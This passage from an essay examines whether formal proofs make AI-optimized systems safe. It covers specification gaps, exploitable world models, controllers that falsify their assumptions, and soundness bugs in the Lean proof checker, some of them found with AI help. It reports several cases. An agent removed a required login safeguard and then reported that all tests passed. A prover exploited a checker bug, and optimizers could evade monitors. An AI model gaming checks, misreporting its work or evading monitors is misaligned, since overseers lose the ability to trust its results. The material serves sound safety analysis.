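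Another problem, Erdős 507, concerns the smallest triangle formed by three distinct points from a set. According to *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the Lean version allowed a triangle to use the same point twice, which gives an area of zero. The paper also warns about problems in which the solver supplies an answer as well as a proof. If the task is to find the largest possible value of something, a solver could define its answer as "the largest possible value". The theorem would then state that this value equals itself, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

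The mistake can also come from the original source. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. In the forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a condition, and without that condition the problem follows from a known theorem. Aristotle had solved this easier version within hours.

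Many translation errors make a statement harder or impossible to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a true inequality that missing parentheses made unprovable. It also describes a competition problem that became easier because the translator added three assumptions. In *Formal Conjectures*, an audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Only three of these were weaker than intended, and at most two had a trivial shortcut. Most translations in that sample were sound, but a search can still find the few that aren't.

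### Compilers and undefined cases in C

A search can exploit a specification without learning or dishonesty. An ordinary compiler is an optimizer that looks for faster machine code, and its specification is the programming language's standard. The C standard leaves some cases undefined, such as reading through a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing), and the compiler may do anything if a program reaches one of them.

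```
int next(int *p) {
    int v = *p;
    if (p == NULL) return -1;
    return v + 1;
}
```

The programmer meant the second line of the body to catch null pointers, but the line above it already dereferences p. If p is not null, the check does nothing. If p is null, the program's behavior is already undefined, and the standard places no further requirements on it. Deleting the check therefore complies with the standard in both cases and makes the program faster.

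In 2009 a deletion like this turned an ordinary bug in Linux's networking code into a security hole. An attacker with an account on the machine could place data at address zero, so that reading through the null pointer succeeded. The check should have stopped the function at that point, but the compiler had removed it, so the attacker could go on to take control of the machine. Linux developers responded by setting a compiler option that keeps such checks.

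A proof that the compiler followed the C standard would not have prevented this, because the standard allowed the deletion. The option helped because it made the specification stricter. The unwanted result was also the faster one, as the fourth step of the critics' argument predicts.

### What happens to anything the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective must end badly. In its model, a state of the world s consists of L numbers, each measuring something a person values. The person's utility U(s) increases with every number. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those with C(s) ≤ 0. C also increases with every number, so once the resources are fully used, raising one number means lowering another. Each number also has a minimum value.

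The person gives a machine an objective that depends on only some of these numbers and increases with each one it includes. The machine then changes the world until the objective is as high as possible, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise something in the objective.

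The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the machine raises revenue and engagement together, utility climbs to 20, when all four values equal 5, and then falls. When the objective reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are zero, and utility is about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

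The second theorem gives the conditions for a much worse outcome. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or takes utility below u. Then, for any u, however low, utility will end at or below u if at least one omitted number has a low enough floor. The guarantee holds only under this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is met, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the separate numbers, costs never become negligible, and each number's benefit relative to its cost steadily declines towards zero.

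This result doesn't transfer directly to proof. A program either meets a specification or fails it, so a search that stops at the first accepted program puts no further pressure on whatever the specification leaves out. The theorem is more relevant if the search then maximizes speed or profit among the accepted programs. The theorem also assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources and that optimization continues to its limit. A meta-review from NeurIPS, which published the paper, praised it for formalizing an important issue but raised a concern about how far the results apply to real settings.

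Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion about general-purpose AI. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a poor guide once people optimize for it. They argue that nobody can fully translate a developer's intentions into a formal objective and that strong optimization can make even a small gap disastrous. Since nobody can tell beforehand how much optimization would lead to disaster, they want to limit it. Their premise is plausible for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general, but much less so for a sorting function, which has a complete specification of its output. Many gaps may also be harmless, even if nobody can prove it in advance.

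Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The person can regularly update the objective as circumstances change, or the machine can be forbidden to change anything the objective omits. Under the second remedy, a suitable objective can increase only if utility does. Dafny has a version of this rule for computer memory. A method must list the existing objects it may modify, and the verifier checks that it doesn't modify the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the list is hard to write when the machine acts on the world outside its own memory.

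### Forbidding harms instead of describing the task

Defenders of proof can reply that a specification can forbid certain harms without describing the whole task. Anthropic took this approach with open-source libraries, where its proofs rule out crashes but not wrong output.

In the model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a ban raises the minimum value of one of the omitted numbers. Utility increases with every number, so it can't fall below its value when all of them are at their minimums. Enough bans therefore limit the damage. But one very low minimum is enough for the second theorem to apply, so the bans have to cover every way things could go disastrously wrong. This is still easier than describing everything people want, though it requires a good idea of the dangers.

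A ban is also easiest to write when the harm happens inside the computer. "Never write outside the buffer" refers only to memory addresses, whereas "never cause a road accident" requires a formal description of roads and drivers, which depends on assumptions about the environment. Bans do not ensure that the program is useful, so an engineer has to check its usefulness another way, often with a test.

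### Tests depend on a specification too

A tester also has to decide what counts as a right answer, so a weak specification is not in itself a reason to prefer tests. The developers of the large C compiler in *SpecBench* forgot to test whether it rejected invalid programs, and the same omission in a formal specification would have had the same effect. A test that checks only that a result is at least zero has the same gap as Tan's contract and covers fewer inputs.

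However, tests often contain different information from contracts. A test with a known answer fixes the entire output for one input, while a contract may fix only one property of the output for all inputs. One test whose correct answer is positive would have exposed `result := 0`. Testing a sorting function on 3, 1, 2 rules out the first three wrong programs in the table, and testing it on a list with a repeated entry, such as 3, 1, 1, rules out the fourth.

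A few examples with known answers are therefore an easy way to catch a weak specification, and the proof can then cover the rare inputs that the examples miss. The two methods work best together if different people write the examples and the specification, since one person might forget the same requirement in both.

### Attacking the specification before using it

A specification also stays the same while the generator searches, so people can try to find its faults before relying on it. *Formal Conjectures* already contained several statements when researchers announced solutions to them, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A formal proof of the existing statement confirmed that result. Nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, although the statement might still have contained an older mistake.

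A vacuity check is a useful precaution that looks for requirements satisfied for a trivial reason. For a theorem of the form "if H, then G", a program tries to derive a contradiction from H. If it succeeds, the theorem is true whatever G is. For a method with a contract, an engineer can add a false postcondition, such as 1 = 2. If the verifier still accepts a method that clearly finishes, the "requires" clauses probably contradict each other. A vacuity check won't catch a contract that merely asks too little, but testing whether trivial programs pass, such as one that returns zero or an empty list, can help.

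Ammanamanchi and colleagues built automatic checks of this kind for Lean. Their programs also look for counterexamples and for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from the usual rules, such as 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. They ran the checks on 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the programs proved there was a defect. Some versions are copies of one another, so these numbers count some defects more than once.

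Another method, mutation, tests whether a specification is strong enough to reject faulty programs. An engineer makes small changes to a correct program, such as dropping the last entry of a list, and checks whether the specification rejects each altered version. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) does this with conditions that language models insert into correct programs. Many of the conditions, such as one stating that the length of a list was at least zero, were too weak to tell the correct program from a faulty one.

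The engineer can also change the specification instead of the program. If the engineer adds a requirement that the existing ones don't imply, and the intended program still passes, the original specification left something open. Adding "the output is as long as the input" to the first sorting specification would reveal such a gap. The engineer then has to decide whether the gap matters.

These checks are a kind of testing, so they can miss faults nobody thought to look for. A proof can't replace them, because what a person wants is not a formal statement. Still, testing a specification is easier than testing a program from a hostile generator, since the specification does not change in response to the tests. This advantage disappears if the generator also writes the specification and can revise it until it passes.

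*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) checks for contradictions between the written description of a programming task and its tests. Such contradictions matter because an agent may do harm to satisfy a faulty test. In one example, an agent removed a login security measure that the task description required it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard uses three AI agents. One reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean, and the third matches the tests' inputs to the specification's. Lean then runs the specification on the test inputs. If the result differs from a test's expected answer, Lean's kernel checks a proof of the disagreement. Any program that agreed with the specification would fail that test.

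In a trial on tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conflict in 51.1 per cent of cases. It wrongly found no conflict in 8.1 per cent and reached no conclusion in 34.9 per cent. When the same model simply judged whether the description and tests agreed, it missed 39.8 per cent of the conflicts. But SpecGuard raised more false alarms on the uncorrupted tasks, at 6.0 per cent compared with 2.3 per cent. On 22 real conflicts from software projects, it detected nine and proved eight of them.

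The proof shows only that the two translations disagree, and either of them could be wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the original task. SpecGuard also checks only for contradictions, so it can miss a requirement that is too weak. A correct answer to Tan's task would also have been at least zero, so the contract that accepted `result := 0` would not have contradicted a correct set of tests.

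## When the optimizer turns to the world model

Even a specification with no gaps protects people only if the world behaves as the proof assumes, so critics of proof have a second reply, about the world model. Every model of a physical or social system contains errors, and some of those errors make a dangerous plan look safe. As with blind selection among programs, the more plans a search tries, the more likely it is to return one that passes only because the model is wrong.

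### How a search selects errors

Suppose a chemical plant needs a plan for running a reactor, and the specification is that the temperature must never exceed 100 degrees. A model predicts the peak temperature for each plan. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 2 degrees. Suppose also, as a bad case, that every available plan would really heat the reactor to 105 degrees.

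A single plan then looks safe only if the model underestimates its peak by at least 5 degrees, or 2.5σ, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. A search through a million plans will find about 6,200 that look safe, each with a valid proof. The largest of a million such errors is about 4.9σ on average, so the coolest-looking plan will have a predicted peak of about 95 degrees. The model is still accurate to within a few degrees on a typical plan, but the search selects plans whose peaks the model underestimates by at least 5 degrees.

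A safety margin would solve this version of the problem. The largest error grows slowly with the number of plans, from about 3.2σ for a thousand to 4.9σ for a million and 6.1σ for a billion. If the operators accepted only predicted peaks of 85 degrees or less, the chance of approving a plan that actually exceeds 100 would be below one in ten thousand, even after a billion attempts. The search may also find plans that are actually better. If the plans' true peaks vary as much as the model's errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average.

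Real errors seldom follow such a regular pattern. Suppose that in one plan out of 100,000, much of the heat comes from a reaction that the model leaves out, so the model predicts 55 degrees instead of 105. The typical error rises only from 2.00 to 2.01 degrees, and a check on a few thousand random plans would probably miss the problem. But a search through a million plans will find about ten of these, and they will look like the ten coolest. The margin of 15 degrees doesn't help against an error of 50. A searcher who understands the chemistry could find such a plan without trying a million.

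### Bounds that survive any search

A uniform error bound limits a model's error in every situation the optimizer can reach, not only on average. If the reactor model is never wrong by more than 6 degrees, a plan with a predicted peak of 94 degrees can't actually exceed 100. This remains true however many plans the optimizer tries and whatever the purpose of the search. The second reply therefore depends on whether anyone can establish such a bound.

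Measurements alone can't establish the bound, because it covers plans that nobody has tried. Engineers also need a general argument, for example that the ingredients contain only enough energy to heat the reactor by a certain amount. That argument assumes that they know all the ingredients.

Small errors can also add up over time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this for policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. If policies can vary continuously, any model that distinguishes between policies but doesn't match their true ranking exactly must reverse at least one pair. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. However, the reversal may be tiny, and according to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

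Its second theorem limits how large the reversals can be. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for a single step, over all situations and actions. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the planner gives later points less weight, so that it effectively looks H steps ahead. If

H ≤ 1 + 1/√δ,

then the model and reality can't each prefer a different policy by more than one point. With δ = 0.001, this allows the planner to look about 33 steps ahead. Looking 100 steps ahead would require δ to be about 0.0001, so planning three times as far takes a model roughly ten times as accurate.

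The theorem takes δ as given, but δ is a maximum over all situations, so finding it is the same problem as finding a uniform error bound. The theorem also concerns how well the model ranks plans, whereas a safety proof must show that plans stay within a limit. A model that overestimates every danger may rank plans badly without ever classifying an unsafe one as safe.

### Playing inside a learned game

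A well-known case of an agent exploiting a model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a level of the shooting game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. They then trained an agent entirely inside this learned game and moved it to the real one. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

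In early experiments, the agent found ways to move that stopped the monsters in the learned game from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as playing the model and not the game. The agent also had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

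Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned game more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the agent with an almost perfect simulated score did no better than chance. A proof that the agent would nearly always survive in the learned game could have been valid, but it would have been useless for predicting how the agent would do in the real one.

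At the temperature in the first row, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so exploitation doesn't explain all of the low scores there. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the agent had to find the movements that made them vanish. More randomness made the tricks less reliable, but too much made the learned game too hard. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the learned one. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell which temperature worked best only because they had the real game to test on.

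*RENEW* (2026) still treats exploitation as the central vulnerability of planning inside a learned model, but exploitation doesn't always happen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores for an agent that swings a jointed pendulum upright, and found only small differences across three training runs. The paper suggests the differences are small because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so errors have little time to build up. That fits the theorem about horizons, although the comparison covers a single task.

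### Controllers that break their own assumptions

An optimizer can also make an accurate world model false. In reactive synthesis, engineers write requirements for a controller, and a program constructs a controller that provably meets them. Usually, the controller must satisfy certain guarantees if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. Such a requirement holds trivially when the assumptions are false, so a controller can meet it by making them false.

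Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets hurt, and then injures one. Their example is a controller that must answer each request in the next time step, under the assumptions that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. If the controller never answers, the next request would have to be a repeat, so the assumptions can't both hold. A controller that does nothing therefore meets the specification.

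*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, which it can't do if the other robot blocks the middle of the maze forever. The engineers therefore assume that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners. The robots could take turns, but a standard synthesis tool produced a controller that parks in one of the other robot's corners, or in the middle, and stays there. The controlled robot then doesn't keep visiting its own corners, but it also prevents the other robot from making its visits, so the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

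The standard algorithm returned a blocking controller for all five sizes of maze. These controllers were smaller and usually much quicker to compute than ones that let the other robot through. For the widest maze, the blocking controller had 397 states and the non-blocking one had 14,259. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the rules so that the other robot could jump over the first, blocking became impossible, and the same algorithm produced controllers that performed the intended task. Blocking was easier whenever the specification allowed it, though nothing in the algorithm favored it.

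The assumption was a fair description of the other robot as long as the first one left it alone, so no amount of observation before the controller started work would have shown a problem. One could still fault the specification for letting a broken assumption count as success.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the surroundings be able to satisfy an assumption, so that the system can't trivially falsify it. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes an analysis that finds the positions from which a controller could break an assumption, so that designers can examine them. Majumdar and colleagues add the requirement that the other robot always have a way to reach its goals. Their algorithm took roughly ten times as long as the standard one on some of the mazes, but its running time grows at the same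 rate with problem size.

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) rank controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment and construct the most cooperative one possible. The best controller makes both the assumptions and the guarantees true by itself. If that is impossible, a controller may still be able to meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, while always leaving the environment a chance to satisfy those assumptions.

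These remedies work only as well as the model of the surroundings. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the other robot might have to go back and recharge its battery before reaching its next corner. If the model omits the battery, the improved controller can leave open a route that the other robot cannot use.

A controller also needs to behave sensibly when an assumption fails without being deliberately broken. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that is required to work only when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, it could stop serving planes altogether without violating its specification. None of the methods they reviewed in 2014 dealt well with both this problem and deliberate assumption-breaking.

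### What verified software runs on

Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about other code and about hardware. Unlike the assumptions about the robots, some of these may never have been written down. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the verified protocols.

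A programmer's attack on lean-zip, the verified compression library, led to a similar result in April 2026, when it exposed a fault in the Lean 4 runtime (kirancodes.me). A zip file records the size of its compressed data, and a specially made 156-byte file gave that size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, and the total wrapped round to 23. The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes of memory and then allowed a read of up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because those proofs assume that the runtime works correctly.

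The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads zip headers, which had no theorems. That code passed on the claimed size without comparing it with the real size of the file, so a small file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The post cites a 2011 study of CompCert, the verified C compiler, which found bugs in the unverified part but none in the verified optimization steps.

Hardware can fail in ways that a program's proof leaves out. The proof for insertion sort assumed that memory keeps its contents. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no permission to write. In 2015 researchers at Google used this to take control of a Linux machine. Such changes would be rare in ordinary use and seldom help anyone, but an attacker can cause them deliberately and keep trying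 until one is useful. The rounding errors that defeated verified image classifiers are another example.

Engineers can extend a proof to cover more of the system, as Anthropic did by working with compiled code. The proof always assumes that some lower layer works correctly. But the machine is still the easiest part of the world to model well, because many programs share the same runtimes and chips, and one repair can protect all of them.

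A model can also leave out an entire route, as the description of the tested sandbox did in the Hugging Face incident. Kang and Kim note that if engineers can list every route out of a sandbox, they can check the whole list. The remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the system they deploy.

### Whether anyone can write a good enough model

The guaranteed safe AI proposal needs world models for much larger settings than a computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing library, objected to this in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), telling an audience of researchers, "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. He favours formal verification as one method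 among several but thinks many papers promise too much.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of a DNA synthesis machine that verifies that each sequence is safe for humans before making it. He calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that predicting what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating a whole body for years, starting from measurements that nobody can take. They also note that driverless cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

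Defenders of the proposal, including some who helped write it, answer that a model doesn't have to be precise to be right. They want what they call a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system could do and perhaps much more. To rule out an infection, they suggest, one could check whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, without predicting how ill anyone would become. A machine could reject every sequence for which it can't rule out cell entry, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

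This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but the model is conservative only about the danger its designers had in mind. A toxin can do harm without helping a virus enter a cell, and someone could insert a sequence into cells by other means. An optimizer searching for a harmful sequence would have reason to try these routes first.

Another defence removes most of the biology from the proof. A board of experts approves a list of sequences, and the proof has to show only that the machine will make nothing else. That is a realistic specification for a computer system, though the proof would also have to cover physical tampering. The board would still rely on tests and expert judgement to decide which sequences are safe.

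Defenders also argue that engineers already understand the world well enough to build bridges that stand. Critics reply that design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted a collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still falls. The reactor example supports the critics, because experience with honest designs shows only how the rules perform on honest designs. Defenders agree that present engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. They want designers to state which kinds of attack a system must withstand and to prove claims about those attacks.

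Part of the disagreement is about scope. Some defenders accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, since nobody can formally describe everything a conversation might lead to. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that science understands fairly well. Critics may still doubt that these uses cover enough of the danger. For a power grid, the two sides could at least argue about particular error bounds.

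### Loose models, sets of models and monitors

A deliberately loose model replaces exact values with ranges. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one behind takes half a second to react. If both brake at exactly 7 metres per second squared, a gap of 10 metres is enough. A cautious designer might assume only that the rear car brakes at a rate of at least 5 and the front car at a rate of at most 9. The rear car then needs up to 50 metres to stop, the front car may stop in about 22, and the safe gap grows to about 28 metres.

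The larger gap protects against every combination within those ranges, including any an adversary chooses. But fewer cars fit on the road, and with wide enough ranges the controller might not drive at all. The proof also doesn't apply outside those ranges. On ice, where the rear car might brake at only 2 m/s², it would need 110 metres to stop.

Engineers can use several models instead of widening one, and require a plan to be safe in all of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes established methods that plan for the worst case within a set of models, and one that treats uncertain situations as dead ends. In the reactor example, about 6,200 of the million dangerous plans passed a single model. If three models made independent errors, we would expect only about 0.24 to pass all three.

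The models' independence matters because if all three leave out the same reaction, plans that depend on it will look safe in every one of them. Models that engineers fit to the same data are likely to share mistakes of this kind. A worst-case method gives a true guarantee if at least one model in the set describes reality correctly, but no calculation using only those models can show that one does.

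After deployment, a runtime monitor compares what the system observes with what the model predicts and hands control to a simpler backup if they differ too much. If the model predicts that the reactor will be at 60 degrees and the sensor reads 80, the monitor can start emergency cooling even if nobody knows which reaction the model left out.

In one version of this design, the main controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system back to safety. Engineers then need to verify the main controller only a few steps ahead, which helps because prediction errors grow with each step. But judging whether the backup could still recover also depends on a model. If the reaction missing from that model takes two seconds and cooling takes ten, the monitor will detect the problem too late. Some systems, such as an aircraft that can't stop in the air, also have no safe state to return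 to.

A monitor is another check, so an optimizer can search for ways past it. The optimizer might find actions that keep every measured value normal while harm builds up somewhere without a sensor. Some critics ask why anyone with a real guarantee would need a monitor. Defenders reasonably answer that the proof is only as reliable as the model, and the monitor may catch some of the model's mistakes.

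### Tests on the real system

A test on the real system doesn't need a world model, because the system determines the result. One round of the real Doom would have raised doubts about the agent that scored 2,086 in the learned game. The fuzzer that tested lean-zip ran the program together with its runtime, so it could find a fault in code that the proofs assumed to be correct.

A test of the real system covers only the conditions it is run under. If a memory chip withstands Rowhammer in the laboratory, that is little evidence that another manufacturer's chip will, and a car that stops in time on a dry road may not do so on ice. Many such tests also use a copy of the system, which can differ from the deployed one just as a formal model can.

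Testers can improve their chances of finding the model's errors by trying the plans that the search prefers. In the reactor example, a thousand trials of random plans would mostly confirm that the model is accurate to within a few degrees. A single trial of the plan with the lowest predicted peak would reveal a peak of 105 degrees instead of the predicted 95.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training an agent in the learned game, letting it play the real game, using the new recordings to improve the model, and repeating the process. This resembles how STOKE turns each counterexample into a new test, with the real game in place of the validator. Each round corrects only the errors the agent has run into. Losing a game does no harm, but a reactor's operators would have to stop a trial before it became dangerous, and they would need some model of the reactor to decide when.

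## When the optimizer turns to the proof checker

Even with a complete specification and an accurate world model, a proof protects people only if the checker rejects invalid proofs. The third reply from critics of proof is that the checker is a program, and programs have bugs. A search rewarded for accepted proofs gets the same reward for an invalid proof that the checker accepts as for a valid one. If the program being verified is unsafe, it has no valid proof, so the search can get the reward only through a fault in the checker. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* states the critics' conclusion in its title.

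A fault in the checker can do more damage than a weak specification. The contract that accepted `result := 0` let through only programs that fitted its particular gap. A fault in the checker often lets an attacker prove False, the statement that is never true, and every other statement follows from False. If someone has proved both P and its opposite, then "P or Q" follows from P, for any Q. Since P is also false, Q must be true, and Q could be "this program has no backdoor". Programmers call this kind of fault a soundness bug, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs.

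### A small kernel and what surrounds it

The usual protection is to keep the trusted part of the proof checker small. In Lean, that part is the kernel. People and AI systems write Lean proofs using tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. Tactics can be complicated and even buggy without having to be trusted, because the kernel checks the explicit proof they produce. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair (a, b), where a is a proof of A and b is a proof of B, and returns (b, a). The kernel checks that the new pair has the right parts in the right order.

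The kernel is more complicated than this example suggests. It has to recognize that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, which takes calculation, and it has to check every new definition of a data type. It also depends on a runtime that manages memory and on a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Outside the kernel are the front end, which turns typed text into formal statements and proofs, and the compiler. Different faults need different defences:

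| Kind of fault | Defence |
|---|---|
| The front end reports success for a theorem that the kernel never checked | Confirm that the theorem exists and run its proof through the kernel again |
| A submitted file runs code that tampers with the checker or the statement | Build the file in a sandbox and check the proof outside it |
| Compiled code gives a different answer from its logical definition | Reject proofs that rely on compiled code |
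| The kernel leaves out a check | Also use a kernel that somebody else wrote independently |
| The runtime or the arithmetic library misleads the kernel | Also use a kernel that shares neither |

How much of this a user needs depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, even if no deception was intended.

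### From a prover's accident to deliberate attacks

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, is the clearest case of a prover coming upon a fault during ordinary work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of its claimed proofs were invalid, one for the benchmark miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, one tactic could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and the usual warning about an unfinished proof did not appear. The kernel worked correctly. DeepSeek could have caught the problem by confirming that each theorem existed after the proof had run. Users discussed the fault in early May 2025, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0.

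The effect on the scores was probably small. Rute (2025) expected DeepSeek's miniF2F result to fall by one solution, less than a percentage point. But he noticed that a step which helped trigger the fault was common in proofs by the smaller version of the model, which suggests that training may have reinforced it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are enough to show that a prover can learn to use a bug nobody asked it to find, but not to support a claim about every loophole.

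In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took part in a search for faults in proof checkers. The search found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the system that checked Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, and none in Lean's official kernel. This is not a fair comparison of the two systems' soundness, because the model had different expert hints for each.

Lean's good result also didn't last, because Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in its kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently after deliberately searching for one. The developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added little practical danger.

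The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved it. Lean accepted Kumar's proof even though it was invalid.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an explanation of the cause by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Some data types contain other structures built from the same type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an extra definition to handle these, and while building it, the kernel dropped certain arguments without checking them. A nonsensical argument could therefore go unnoticed and lead to a proof of False. The front end does check these arguments,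 so the attack has to send the data type's definition straight to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Kumar with discovering the bug, but leaves it unclear whether he had asked the model to find a fault or to settle the conjecture. His proof also got past an older version of a second, independent kernel by exploiting an unrelated fault in that kernel, so it looks more like an attack on the checkers than an accident.

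The developers then reviewed the kernel more broadly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes, including the July repairs. Five fixed definite soundness problems, and one fixed a possible problem. The others mostly added checks as a precaution.

Within two weeks of that release, the developers had also repaired three faults reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found them in a deliberate search using the company's internal models. The repairs came out on 21 August, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and are also in version 4.34.0, released on 14 September. It is unclear how long the repairs took after Selsam reported the faults.

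One of the three involved how the kernel stored equalities. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal too. But its equality test can miss real equalities, so comparing a and c directly might fail. The result therefore depended on which comparisons had come earlier, and a carefully built input could turn this into a contradiction. Dijkstra's ALGOL machine also had trouble with the transitivity of equality. In another case, the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition. It treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a safeguard.

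The remaining fault was in the runtime, which counts how many places refer to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow, corrupt the memory the kernel was using and obtain a proof of False. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three faults needed a deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to people who only check their own work.

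The same version fixed a fault in compiled code. The security company Trail of Bits found it while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6, and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). In an extreme case, Lean's compiled function for extracting part of a string returned the whole string, while its logical definition gave an empty one. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's formal proof. Lean's editor marked the short proof as checked, but a list of its axioms included one that a proof by pure logic would not need. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

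This record is strong evidence that a capable search can find faults in a kernel. It is weaker evidence that rewarding a prover for accepted proofs will lead it to those faults, because DeepSeek's prover exploited the front end and the people who found the kernel bugs mostly seem to have been looking for them. The record also shows that an absence of reports means little when nobody is searching hard, as with Lean 3, whose kernel had no soundness bugs reported during its entire release history.

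### Checking a stranger's proof

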